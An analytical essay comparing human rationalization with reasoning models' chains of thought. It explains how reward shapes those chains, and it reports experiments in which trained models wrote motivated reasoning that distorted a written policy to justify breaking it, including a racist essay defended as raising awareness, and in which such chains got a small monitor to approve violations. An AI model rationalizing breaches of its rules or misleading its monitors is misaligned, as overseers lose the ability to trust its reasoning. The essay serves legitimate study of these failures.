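# Where the analogy between human justification and trained chain-of-thought reasoning breaks down

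## Human justification and trained chains of thought

People and language models both sometimes give reasons shaped to fit a choice they already favoured. In a commentary on Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach describe a dieter who eats the last cookie and, when asked why, says it would have gone to waste. They add that the dieter might even believe this, though the desire for the cookie was the real cause. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) gave a language model a written policy telling it to choose whichever option had the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose the immediate payoff. In the reasoning it wrote before its answer, it misread the policy's principle of helpfulness as support for that choice and played down a second principle, about creating value, with the remark "I may not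 even need it in a year".

A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write such a chain through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Safety researchers read these chains for signs of misbehaviour, so it matters whether the reasons in them deserve trust. Psychologists have long asked the same question about the reasons people give, and researchers who study models have borrowed freely from their work. One theory that seems especially relevant comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people evolved to give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others. If they are right, convenient justification is a normal part of human reasoning.

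### The interactionist theory

An older view, which goes back at least to Descartes, holds that reasoning serves the individual thinker, with slower reflection correcting the quick answers of intuition. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber objected that reflection does this badly, because people who reason about a conclusion they have already reached by intuition tend to find support for it instead of correcting the mistake. If reasoning corrects intuition so poorly, it may have a different function.

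They use "function" in its biological sense, to mean an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions and still have a main one. Human feet serve for both running and walking, but their flat-soled build suits walking better, so walking is their main function. Likewise, they claim that the main function of reasoning is exchanging arguments, because its features suit it best to that, though it may sometimes help a solitary thinker.

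The evolutionary account starts from the fact that listeners benefit from what others tell them only if most of it is true, while speakers benefit whenever a message has the effect they want, true or false. Listeners therefore need epistemic vigilance, the checks that protect them from false or self-serving claims. Mercier and Sperber single out two. Listeners adjust their trust to the speaker's competence and goodwill, and they test whether a message coheres with what they already believe. A speaker whom nobody has reason to trust on some matter can still use the second check to persuade listeners by giving an argument, which means offering premises they accept and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of someone who plans to take subway line A. Telling them "take line B" may not change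 their mind, but "line A wasn't working this morning" probably will.

In the theory, reason has two functions. One is argument, as when a couple disagree about which flat to rent. The other is justification, which means giving reasons for one's own beliefs and acts so that other people will judge them acceptable, as the dieter with the cookie does. Mercier now calls this the interactionist theory of reasoning, also known as the "argumentative theory", and places both functions in "dialogic contexts", meaning exchanges between people.

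This account predicts that people should produce one-sided reasons, because listing points against their own position doesn't persuade a listener. Psychologists call this myside bias. It also predicts that people should be lazy in producing reasons, because anticipating every counterargument takes effort, and in conversation it is easier to offer the first decent reason and repair it if the other person objects. Mercier illustrates both predictions with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people must work out what the ball costs. Most people think at once of 10 cents. They then look for arguments in favour of that answer and don't check them carefully, although simple arithmetic shows that the correct answer is 5 cents.

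Evaluating arguments should work differently from producing them. A listener who accepted every argument would be easy to mislead, and one who accepted none would miss useful information, so people should demand good arguments from others and recognise a strong one even when it contradicts their own view. People who cite the theory to justify general cynicism about reasons often leave out this half. Mercier and Sperber complained in 2011 that critics had read them as saying that reasoning is only rhetoric. They replied that it would make no evolutionary sense to address arguments to people who could not tell good ones from bad.

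Problems arise when people produce arguments that no one else evaluates. On Mercier's reading of the evidence, people who reason alone about something they already feel sure of accumulate poorly examined support and grow overconfident, and solitary reasoning also gives them excuses for morally dubious behaviour. Skill doesn't prevent this, since in some studies the best reasoners are the most biased. But a person reasoning alone sometimes fails to find a good enough excuse and gives up the belief or the plan, so human rationalization has to meet some standard of plausibility even without an audience.

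### What the critics dispute

Few critics deny that people reason one-sidedly, but they dispute what this shows about why reasoning exists. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, grants that people often construct arguments for answers that intuition has supplied, and even that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument. He contends that if it did, it later evolved a second use in reflective thinking and in decisions that weigh consequences. *Why reason?* (2018), a review of Mercier and Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason*, finds the evolutionary case well made, apart from minor complaints, and similarly allows that reasoning established for public purposes may also have acquired a private one.

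Mercier and Sperber do not rule this out, but they reply that the pattern of failures still points to argument as the main function of reasoning. Two of their commentators had proposed that reasoning serves individual deliberation even though it has the structure of a dialogue. Mercier and Sperber question why a tool for private thinking would have that structure, since a computer scientist writing a reasoning program would not need it, and most programs of the time reached their conclusions without any exchange between two sides. Present-day reasoning models do write chains full of objections and second thoughts, but they first learned from human text, which is full of dialogue. The dialogic form of their chains could therefore be inherited from that text, so it tells us little about what the reasoning is for.

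Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, instead challenges the evolutionary premises. He argues that Mercier and Sperber's case rests on a claim they never properly defend, that you benefit, in evolutionary terms, from getting other people to believe whatever you already believe. He thinks this claim is false, and he does not find the justificatory function evolutionarily plausible either. Part of an answer is in the 2011 exchange, where Mercier and Sperber say that communicators argue for whatever they benefit from having the audience believe. This claim is more sensible, but it differs from the one Dogramaci rejects. Myside bias favours the opinions people already hold, so the theory still needs a reason to expect that these are, often enough, the opinions they benefit from spreading.

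In a review that Sperber quotes at length in *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes is convinced by the theory's claim that reasoning has a social function, but finds it less convincing that "it was genetic evolution which did the tuning". If social experience did some of the tuning, then people pick up the habit of self-serving justification at least partly by learning which reasons others accept. That would make them more like a system that acquires its habits in training.

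Mercier and Sperber have also had to limit the functions they attribute to reason. *Replies to Critics* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) begins with a response to Karolina Prochownik, who suggested that reason might help people decide whom to ally with. Others had earlier proposed that people argue to show off their intelligence. Mercier and Sperber replied that people can show off with almost anything, and that arguing with the first passable reason they find seems ill-suited to display. They compared reasoning to a crow's drab, serviceable tail rather than a peacock's.

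The best-developed rival account of rationalization is Cushman's. He defines it narrowly, as acting, then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and then often adopting them. The last step needs explaining. In one experiment he cites, participants falsely believed they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. This seems clearly to be an error, and Cushman asks why a mind would have a mechanism for making it.

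Cushman answers that much human behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which carry information even though they do not work by reasoning. For example, pregnant and nursing women in Fiji avoid certain seafood because custom forbids it. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, though the women do not know precisely which or why. If a woman said she avoided the fish because they are dangerous, she would be wrong about the cause, since she was following a norm. But her belief that the fish are dangerous would be true and useful, and she could conclude from it that she should keep them away from her baby. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. Prior knowledge limits which fictions people adopt. Someone who recoils from a snake by instinct is more likely to conclude that snakes bite than that they shoot crossbows, because biting fits with everything else she knows about animals.

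Cushman thought that his account and the social one could both be true, each explaining part of rationalization. Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, a reply printed with Cushman's article, say that the two make conflicting predictions. If the purpose of rationalization were to improve private decisions, an audience should make little difference to it, but in experiments people rationalize less when their acts are private. When researchers asked participants to justify a consumer choice, those in Hong Kong moved towards the compromise option and those in the United States moved away from it, in each case towards the choice their own culture would more readily approve. They argue that people stick to their excuses afterwards because others treat a justification as a commitment to future behaviour, and going back on it damages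 their reputation.

This seems to me the stronger position on when people rationalize and what they say, though the holiday experiment, where participants had nobody obvious to impress, fits Cushman's account better. Other commentators complicate both accounts. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate, and Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubts that rationalization is as well established as the debate assumes. Jason D'Cruz points out that people also rationalize in advance, to overcome their scruples about something they suspect is wrong. A model's chain of thought comes before its answer, so it resembles this anticipatory kind more closely than Cushman's. Cushman's kind also requires the person to keep the concocted belief and use it later. Models meet this requirement only in part,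 because a chain written in one conversation doesn't change the model's parameters unless a developer later trains on it.

### How a reasoning model is made

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In this stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining does not reward honesty or persuasion as such, but the text contains proofs, legal briefs, apologies and excuses, and a model must be able to continue all of them to predict the text well. It can therefore produce human-looking rationalizations before anyone has rewarded it for doing so. Developers usually then train the model on example conversations, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

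Reinforcement learning comes next. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and an answer. A program, another model or a person scores each attempt, and the score serves as the reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. An update to the model then makes the attempts that scored well more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats many times.

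A little notation shows what this does to the chain. Write x for the problem, c for the chain and a for the answer. The model produces the chain first and the answer after it, so the probability of the pair is p(c | x) × p(a | x, c). Suppose that the grader looks only at the answer and returns a reward r(a). In the simplest form of the method, the average update to the parameters follows

E[ r(a) × ( ∇ log p(c | x) + ∇ log p(a | x, c) ) ],

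where E is the average over attempts and ∇ marks the direction in which a change of parameters makes the text more probable. The reward multiplies both terms. A chain that preceded a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the answer, although the grader never read it. Where only sound reasoning reaches the right answer, this favours sound reasoning. Where a bad argument reaches the rewarded answer just as well, nothing in the formula prefers the good one.

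Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, applies these training methods to safety rules. The developer writes a safety policy in ordinary language and trains the model on examples whose chains recall the relevant parts of the policy and apply them to a request. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that has access to the policy. The trained model then works out in its chain which rule applies to a doubtful request and what the rule requires before it answers or refuses. A model that reasons about a rule may handle cases that no example covered. But safety policies contain exceptions, such as those for education or medical need, and applying them takes interpretation, so the reasoning that correctly allows a harmless request can also wrongly justify allowing a harmful one. Howe and Carroll trained a model towards one kind of choice and then put a policy that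 demanded the opposite into its prompt, so they did not test deliberative alignment, which trains the model towards the policy. Their example does show that a chain can discuss a policy principle by principle and still end in a breach of it.

### Biased reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

Three terms for describing chains of thought are easy to confuse. Motivated reasoning is biased towards a conclusion favoured in advance, and it typically emphasises supporting reasons and plays down the rest. Howe and Carroll take the idea from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Post-hoc reasoning is written after the answer is settled, so it does not produce the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain reflects the computation that produced the answer.

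Howe and Carroll argue that whether a model's reasoning is motivated is independent of whether it is faithful. For example, a model might have to recommend either a small sum now or a larger sum in a year, under a policy of favoring the greater long-term benefit. Its reasoning could be motivated or not, and in either case it could be faithful or unfaithful.

| | Unbiased reasoning | Motivated reasoning |
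|---|---|---|
| **Faithful chain** | The chain compares the two sums fairly, and the comparison produces the recommendation to wait. | The chain looks only for grounds to take the money now, finds one, and this one-sided search produces the recommendation. |
| **Unfaithful chain** | A learned shortcut settles on waiting at once. The chain then sets out a fair comparison that had no effect on the answer. | A trained preference settles on the money now. The chain then argues that the policy allows it, and the argument had no effect on the answer. |

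Both chains in the lower row are post-hoc, but a chain can be unfaithful in other ways. For example, it might contribute to the answer but omit another deciding factor, such as a hint in the prompt. Mercier and Sperber have long discussed the human counterpart of the lower row, and they warn against confusing the causal steps of an inference with the logical steps of an argument. On their account, people are aware only of an inference's output, never of the process. If that is right, a person's good argument is weak evidence of how they reached their conclusion, and a similar gap between argument and process in a model should not be surprising.

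The upper right cell causes the most trouble for a monitor, meaning a model or person that reads the chain to spot misbehaviour and whose verdict is not used as reward. A chain in this cell accurately reports how the model reached its answer, but the reasoning is motivated, so a monitor that follows it step by step may be persuaded. Making the chain more faithful would not help. It is also hard to say how common such chains are. Howe and Carroll measured motivated reasoning with a judge model that was given the policy, the request and the chain but not the underlying computation, so its scores cannot separate the upper right cell from the lower right. Faithfulness and motivated reasoning may also be related in practice, even though they are independent in principle. Howe and Carroll wonder whether tasks too hard to solve without a chain would show less motivated reasoning, but they leave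 the question open.

Whether findings about people apply to models depends on five points. Concern for reputation shapes the reasons people give, and training reward would have to shape a model's reasons in a similar way. A chain of thought comes before the answer but may not produce it. People give reasons to listeners who can object and remember, while a model in training is often evaluated only by an automated grader. Developers can reward or penalize the wording of the reasoning, and the effects may differ from those of social pressure on what people say. Finally, people may rationalize to protect a lasting self-image, which a model may not have.

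## How reputation shapes human reasons and reward shapes a model's

Reputation and reward can both produce convenient justifications, but they work differently. According to the interactionist theory, people consider how others will judge them when they give reasons, and those others remember. A colleague who catches someone in a false excuse may distrust them for years. A model in training instead receives a score that covers one attempt at one problem.

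### Reputation as a repeated game

Suppose that a person who has missed a deadline can gain g by giving a false justification. With probability q, somebody exposes it. From then on other people trust the person less, which costs them v in every later round of dealings. Later losses count for less than present ones, so a loss one round away shrinks by a factor d between 0 and 1, a loss two rounds away by d², and so on. The total cost of exposure is v·d + v·d² + v·d³ + …, which equals v·d/(1−d). The false justification stops paying when the expected cost exceeds the gain:

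q · v · d/(1−d) > g

If g = 1, v = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the total loss from exposure is 4.5, so honesty is the better choice when q exceeds 1/4.5, or about 0.22. These numbers are made up to illustrate the logic.

The factor d covers both the chance of meeting again and ordinary impatience. For someone dealing with a stranger in a foreign airport, d might be 0.5. The total loss from exposure would then be only 0.5, so a gain of 1 would outweigh it even if exposure were certain. Among neighbours or colleagues, d is high, so a small risk of exposure is enough to deter people.

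The person can also partly control q by choosing an excuse. "I was stuck in traffic" is hard to check, while "I was in hospital" is likely to prompt questions. An excuse that lowers q to 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.45 and a net gain of 0.55. So concern for reputation leads people to give reasons that will hold up to a particular audience's scrutiny. Honest reasons often hold up best, but not always. This fits Mercier's point that even convenient excuses have to be plausible.

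If others treat a justification as a commitment, as Altay and Mercier argue, the person's own later behaviour can expose it without a lie detector or a hostile questioner. A dieter who says she ate the last cookie because it "would have gone to waste" will look bad if she throws away half a cake in front of the same person the following week.

### How the answer's reward reaches the chain

In reinforcement learning, the grader normally scores each of a language model's attempts without knowing how the model justified its earlier ones. Each attempt at a problem, from the prompt to the final answer, is called an episode. The next episode starts from a fresh prompt, with no record of what the model wrote before. Only the model's parameters, or weights, carry anything over between episodes.

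An update strengthens a chain along with its answer, and breaking the formula down by token shows how evenly it does so. If y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of a whole response to a problem x, first the chain and then the answer, the average update, called the policy gradient, follows

E[ A × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ].

Here A is the advantage, meaning the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward on the same problem. It has no subscript t because the same number multiplies the term for every token, so each word of the chain gets the same credit as the answer.

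In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes a group of responses to the same problem. *OPPO* (2026) gives a response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Every token in the two successful responses gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token in the six failures gets about −0.58. Any false starts, pointless repetition or misreadings of the instructions in the successful responses get the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when a model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results, GRPO likewise applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote in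 a response, but not to the text that came from the environment.

Some methods spread the credit less evenly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) contrasts GRPO with PPO, an older method that estimates a separate advantage for each token. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a variant, VinePPO, that samples several continuations from a point partway through the chain and checks how often they succeed. The credit for the next token is the final reward minus that success rate, so tokens written after success was already nearly certain get almost no credit.

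Finer-grained credit assignment removes some of the waste, but it doesn't favor honest reasoning. Suppose a chain of thought contains a misreading of a safety rule, and that misreading makes the rewarded answer likely. A method that locates the decisive sentence would give the misreading more credit than the surrounding sentences.

### Two competing habits

A convenient habit can spread quickly. In a second hypothetical example, a model handles requests under a written policy. In its chain of thought, it sometimes checks the rule and applies it, and sometimes looks for a reading of the rule that permits what the user wants. The grader favors answers that look helpful, so it rewards the first approach 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time.

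Let p be the share of episodes in which the model looks for a permitting reading, and let z be the log-odds of that habit, log(p/(1−p)). The average reward is 0.4(1−p) + 0.6p, or 0.4 + 0.2p. Its slope with respect to z is 0.2p(1−p), so with a step size of 10, each update adds 2p(1−p) to z. If the model starts with both habits equally common, z rises from 0 to 0.5 in the first update and to about 0.97 in the second. The share p rises from 0.50 to 0.62 to 0.73, and reaches about 0.88 after five updates. Real training uses many more steps, each far smaller.

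The grader still rewards rule-checking in two episodes out of five, but rule-checking becomes less common because only the difference between the two reward rates matters. If the rates were swapped, rule-checking would spread as fast as it now declines. No chain in the example needs to contain a plan to deceive anyone.

Exposure can affect this process only through the score in the same episode. Suppose a false justification adds 1 to the reward and the grader subtracts 0.5 whenever it catches one, the same loss per round as in the reputation example. Without later rounds to multiply the loss, the justification would still add a net 0.5 even if the grader caught it every time. A developer can set a larger penalty, but the grader has to apply it using only the evidence available when it scores the episode. A human excuse that is accepted on Monday can still be exposed on Friday, whereas ordinary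 training doesn't go back and reverse an update if a justification later turns out to be false.

Some episodes, however, contain a long exchange with a simulated user, who may notice when the model contradicts itself, so something like a reputation can form within the episode. People's concern for their own reputations also affects models indirectly, through pretraining text. People often wrote that text with an audience in mind, and the excuses in it are largely ones they thought others would accept.

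Experiments on real training have found similar selection. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems, and sorted their chains into patterns. One pattern for geometry problems, for example, was to verify each inequality along the way, and another was to verify them all at the end. They measured a pattern's success rate by giving a model the opening of a chain written in that pattern and letting it finish. After reinforcement learning, the models relied more on the patterns with high success rates. In some cases the success rates of individual patterns hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from choosing better among methods the model already had.

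They also proved a result about where such training leads, assuming that each pattern's success rate stays fixed. Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy gives each pattern a share proportional to

(its starting share) × exp(its success rate / β).

For the two habits above, β = 0.05 gives a ratio of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the model would look for a permitting reading 98% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that β is often around 0.001 in practice, at which the other habit would almost disappear. In their experiments, "success" meant a correct answer. But the formula includes only the rate of reward, so the model would favour a permitting reading in the same way wherever that reading scored better.

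They also find, in an analysis of a simplified model, that training may take extremely long to find the best pattern if the model rarely uses it at the start, so the patterns it starts with matter. Human text is full of ingenious readings of inconvenient rules, so a model probably won't have to invent the technique.

### Training a preference and then forbidding it

Howe and Carroll gave models a written policy that conflicted with their training. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings. In the first, the model received 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, and training favoured compliance. The other four settings used two sets of just under 300 choices each, one between a safe option and a risky one, and the other between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later. They trained a separate model towards each option in each set. In each setting,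 they kept about a fifth of the examples, roughly 60, for testing.

For each training problem, the model wrote 16 responses, each with a chain and an answer. In the four choice settings, a response scored 1 if it recommended the favoured option and 0 if it did not. For the harmful requests, a second copy of Llama rated from 1 to 10 how fully the response complied. Howe and Carroll then trained the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses with KTO, a preference method that makes responses labelled good more likely and those labelled bad less likely. KTO does not compute the reward-weighted average in the formula above, so the formula describes it only loosely. But a good response includes its chain, so training makes the chain and the answer more likely together. They went through the training set ten times, with new responses each time, and scores usually reached the maximum.

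During testing, the prompt included the opposing policy, called a constitution. As training went on, the models followed the constitution less in all five settings, and their chains of thought distorted it more to fit the trained behavior. In one chain, the model concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. The effect did not depend on harmful content. Models trained to prefer either safe or risky options also found ways around a constitution that required the opposite.

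To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each chain from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). One of the two researchers independently rated 50 of the responses. The two sets of ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. When the scale was reduced to two categories, agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. However, the sample came from one round of training in one setting. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

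The wording of the test prompt probably accounts for part of the effect. In the four choice settings, the model had to say what it believed the right response was before working through the constitution, which encourages it to defend its first thought. Howe and Carroll point out that the model already had the constitution in its prompt when it stated that belief. They also tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the constitution. Compliance was higher on average, but in most settings it still fell over training while motivated reasoning rose, though less smoothly than with the original prompt.

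Unlike the example of the two habits, this experiment had no constitution in the prompt during training, so reward never favoured a misreading of the rules. Reward strengthened an inclination towards one kind of answer, along with the chains of thought that led to it, and the excuses appeared when a rule conflicted with that inclination. This is arguably closer to human motivated reasoning than the example is, because the preference existed before there was anything to excuse. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to the excuses if the rule were present throughout training and the grader kept rewarding breaches of it.

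Howe and Carroll then tested whether these chains could mislead a monitor. They used an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge whether each response was in line with the spirit of the constitution. Among the responses that broke the constitution, they counted those that the monitor flagged when given only the final answer but approved when also given the chain. The count rose over training in every setting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, only 0 to 2 of the 60 responses met this criterion, and the number did not increase with training.

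The small monitor's verdicts never served as reward, so the model was not trained to persuade it. The harmful-request setting leaves a little doubt, because the grader there was a copy of the same Llama model, and training on its scores could have taught the trained model something about what Llama finds acceptable. But the count also rose in the four choice settings, where the scores came from known answers, so the persuasiveness seems to be a by-product. A likely explanation is that both models learned from human arguments, and the trained model can imitate them well enough that the monitor fails to see through them, though the experiment does not test this.

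In the reputation example, a better audience raises q, and a higher q changes what people are willing to say. Gemini was a much better audience than Llama, but neither monitor's verdicts were used in training, so those verdicts neither reduced the excuses that Gemini caught nor reinforced the ones that Llama missed.

Howe and Carroll expect developers to use small, cheap monitors for most of their traffic. The small monitor could pass doubtful cases to a larger one, but it would not flag a case as doubtful after accepting a bad argument. Running the small monitor both with and without the chain of thought, and passing on any case where the verdicts differ, would catch exactly the failures they counted, though it would require extra computation and raise some false alarms.

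### Rewarding only the right answer

Reward can also push a chain of thought in nearly the opposite direction. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no previous training as an assistant, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The reward was 0.9 times accuracy plus 0.1 times correct formatting, and it did not depend on how the model reasoned.

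Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the chains of thought became more like conversations. A judge model detected more questions followed by answers and more conflicts between competing approaches. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as fewer became necessary. At step 40, the chains mostly listed combinations mechanically. By step 120, they included remarks like "Again no luck" and used "we" for the reasoner.

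Here, dialogue in the chain grew under a reward for accuracy, which suggests that it isn't simply inherited from human text. Some evidence also suggests that it helps. In a different model, Kim and colleagues found an internal feature that becomes active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Artificially strengthening this feature raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown problems from 27% to 55%, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 24%. When the feature was strengthened, the model also checked results and returned to earlier steps more often, so the conversational style may help partly because it accompanies these habits.

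Kim and colleagues connect their findings to Mercier and Sperber's view that reasoning evolved as a social process. The connection is looser than it seems, because Mercier and Sperber expect the useful objections to come from other people, whereas in Countdown the reward leads the model to question its own answers. A first answer that misses the target earns only the small formatting reward, so a chain that questions it has a better chance of a high score.

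The two experiments are not a clean test of what reward does, because they used different models, tasks and training methods and measured different things. Countdown offers no tempting wrong conclusion to defend, and a chain of thought can be full of self-questioning and still reach the conclusion a trained preference favors. Kim and colleagues also used models of only 3 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic and on telling true political headlines from false ones. A better test would train the same model on the same choices under a written rule, rewarding accuracy in one run and a preference the rule forbids in the other.

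### Reasoning that outlives its use

Some of the text that reward makes common in a chain has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model learns to decide refund requests, and the grader applies a hidden rule that any refund under $50 should be approved. Early in training, a few chains happen to praise the customer's honesty before approving a small refund. They score well, so the praise becomes more frequent. Later the model learns to respond directly to the amount as it writes its decision. The praise no longer affects the decision, but it still comes before rewarded answers, so training has no particular tendency to remove it. Once every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the reward stops changing the chain.

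Some patterns in a model's reasoning once correlated with reward and persist although the answer no longer depends on them. Safety researchers call this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with body parts that have lost their function, such as the hip bones of whales. A penalty for long chains of thought might remove these patterns, but it would also put optimization pressure on the reasoning itself.

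In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with a reward that depended only on the answer. To measure the causal importance of the chain of thought, they cut it off after each token in turn, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full chain. If the two are close at every cut, the answer was settled before the chain began. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, which is close to no influence.

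They then trained the same model to answer without a chain of thought. This worked about as well as training with reasoning on tasks where the chains had ended up with little influence and an outside reader could learn little about the answer from them. On the remaining tasks, the chain gave an average advantage of 18 percentage points.

These results fit the idea of vestigial reasoning but don't prove that it is common. Many of the chains had little influence on the answer even before training, so they had no function to lose. Vestigial reasoning is more plausible on the tasks where the chain's causal importance fell. On one that required a series of operations on a matrix, accuracy could improve while the chains shrank to vague plans that no longer carried out the steps. On Countdown, however, the chain's influence on the answer increased. So the conversational reasoning that Kim and colleagues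 observed on that game probably influences the answer, although individual remarks in it may not.

A sentence that reads like an excuse may therefore not serve as one. It could be left over from an earlier stage of training. People use idle phrases too, but a person who keeps giving bad reasons to other people tends to lose their trust. An idle sentence in a chain doesn't lower the model's reward as long as the answer scores well. Howe and Carroll believe that their tasks did not require a chain at all, so the preference-supporting chains in their experiment might be partly of this kind.

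### Reinforcement in the brain

One objection is that people learn by reinforcement too. The brain strengthens actions that turn out well, partly through dopamine, and on one view similar circuits also select thoughts, so that a thought that brings relief becomes more likely to return and an unpleasant one fades from attention. For example, someone watching a show alone when they should be asleep thinks "this episode is nearly over", feels better and keeps watching, even though no reputation is at stake. If motivated reasoning works this way, a person's excuses come from a training signal much as a model's do, and the difference between reputation and reward is smaller than it seemed.

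The objection has some force. An account based on feelings easily explains private excuses, and it also explains excuses that do social harm, such as inventing a story when a plain apology would have gone down better. The repeated game can accommodate the second case by lowering d, which makes the person more impatient. At d = 0.6, the total loss from exposure is only 0.75, and the person will make the excuse even when discovery is certain. But this only restates that the person is short-sighted, and the account based on feelings better explains why.

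That account has more trouble explaining the evidence that people rationalize less when their acts are private. It needs the further assumption that an audience makes guilt or embarrassment worse. This assumption is reasonable, and it suggests that the two accounts are mostly compatible. People feel ashamed, or expect to, rather than calculating v·d/(1−d) before they speak, and that feeling may be how the long-run value of a good reputation affects them in the moment. If Heyes is right that social experience helps to tune human reasoning, this kind of reinforcement is a natural way for that to happen.

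Reward shapes the reasoning of people as well as models. In both, a learned preference can bias reasoning towards a favoured conclusion even without an audience, and to that extent the human findings may well apply to models.

Three differences remain. First, a comforting thought relieves a person immediately, whether or not it leads to a good decision, while a reward for the answer alone strengthens a thought only because it came before an answer that scored well. In this respect, people are more like a model whose grader reads the chain. Second, people keep learning from every excuse that works, but a deployed model normally learns nothing when a user accepts a poor justification. Third, a person's unease can reflect the trust they stand to lose next month. A model may write in its chain that it would be wrong to lose the user's trust, because people often write such things, but the training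 update contains no term for anything that happens after the episode ends.

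## Whether the reasoning produces the answer or follows it

A chain of thought can persist through training even when it doesn't help produce the answer. Many psychologists similarly argue that people usually reach a conclusion by intuition and come up with reasons afterwards. Two classic experiments support this view of people.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson report asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory about what causes such behaviour, because they cannot observe the real cause.

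In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In 3 of the 15 trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed the swap, they explained a choice they had never made, and some pointed to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

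In both experiments, people gave their reasons after choosing, when the reasons could no longer affect the choice. The results show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in a decision, but not that thinking beforehand is useless. Hardly anyone can multiply 4,817 by 396 without working through the steps. A chain of thought also comes before the answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that this doesn't mean it causes the answer.

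### How written steps add computation

A language model computes each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Suppose that it has 40 layers and that each can do one step of a calculation. Steps that don't depend on each other can run side by side, but a calculation with 41 steps, each needing the result of the one before, won't fit into a single token. Writing gets around this limit. The output of the last layer becomes a token, that token enters at the first layer when the model computes the next one, and 40 more layers can build on it. If f is one pass through the layers, a direct answer to a problem x is

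a = f(x),

while an answer after a chain of T tokens is

c₁ = f(x), c₂ = f(x, c₁), …, a = f(x, c₁, …, c_T).

A chain of T tokens raises the longest possible run of dependent steps from 40 to 40 × (T + 1), which is 4,040 for a chain of 100 tokens. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) cites several theoretical papers for the general point that a chain gives a model a larger workspace and lets it compute more.

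Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps two of the cups 200 times. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to do one easy step at a time. Without those notes, it would have to track the whole sequence at once. By contrast, a model can probably tell in one pass that reading someone's diary without permission is rude, so it doesn't need a chain of thought to reach that answer, though it can still write one.

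Test scores show the same contrast. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with and without a chain of thought. On algebra problems with five options, the models scored 22–29% when they answered directly, barely better than guessing, and 34–53% with a chain. On questions of everyday knowledge, they scored 62–71% directly. With a chain, two of them rose to 74% and 77%, and the third did slightly worse. A model that can only guess at an algebra problem without a chain can't have had the right answer before it started writing, though it may have had a wrong one.

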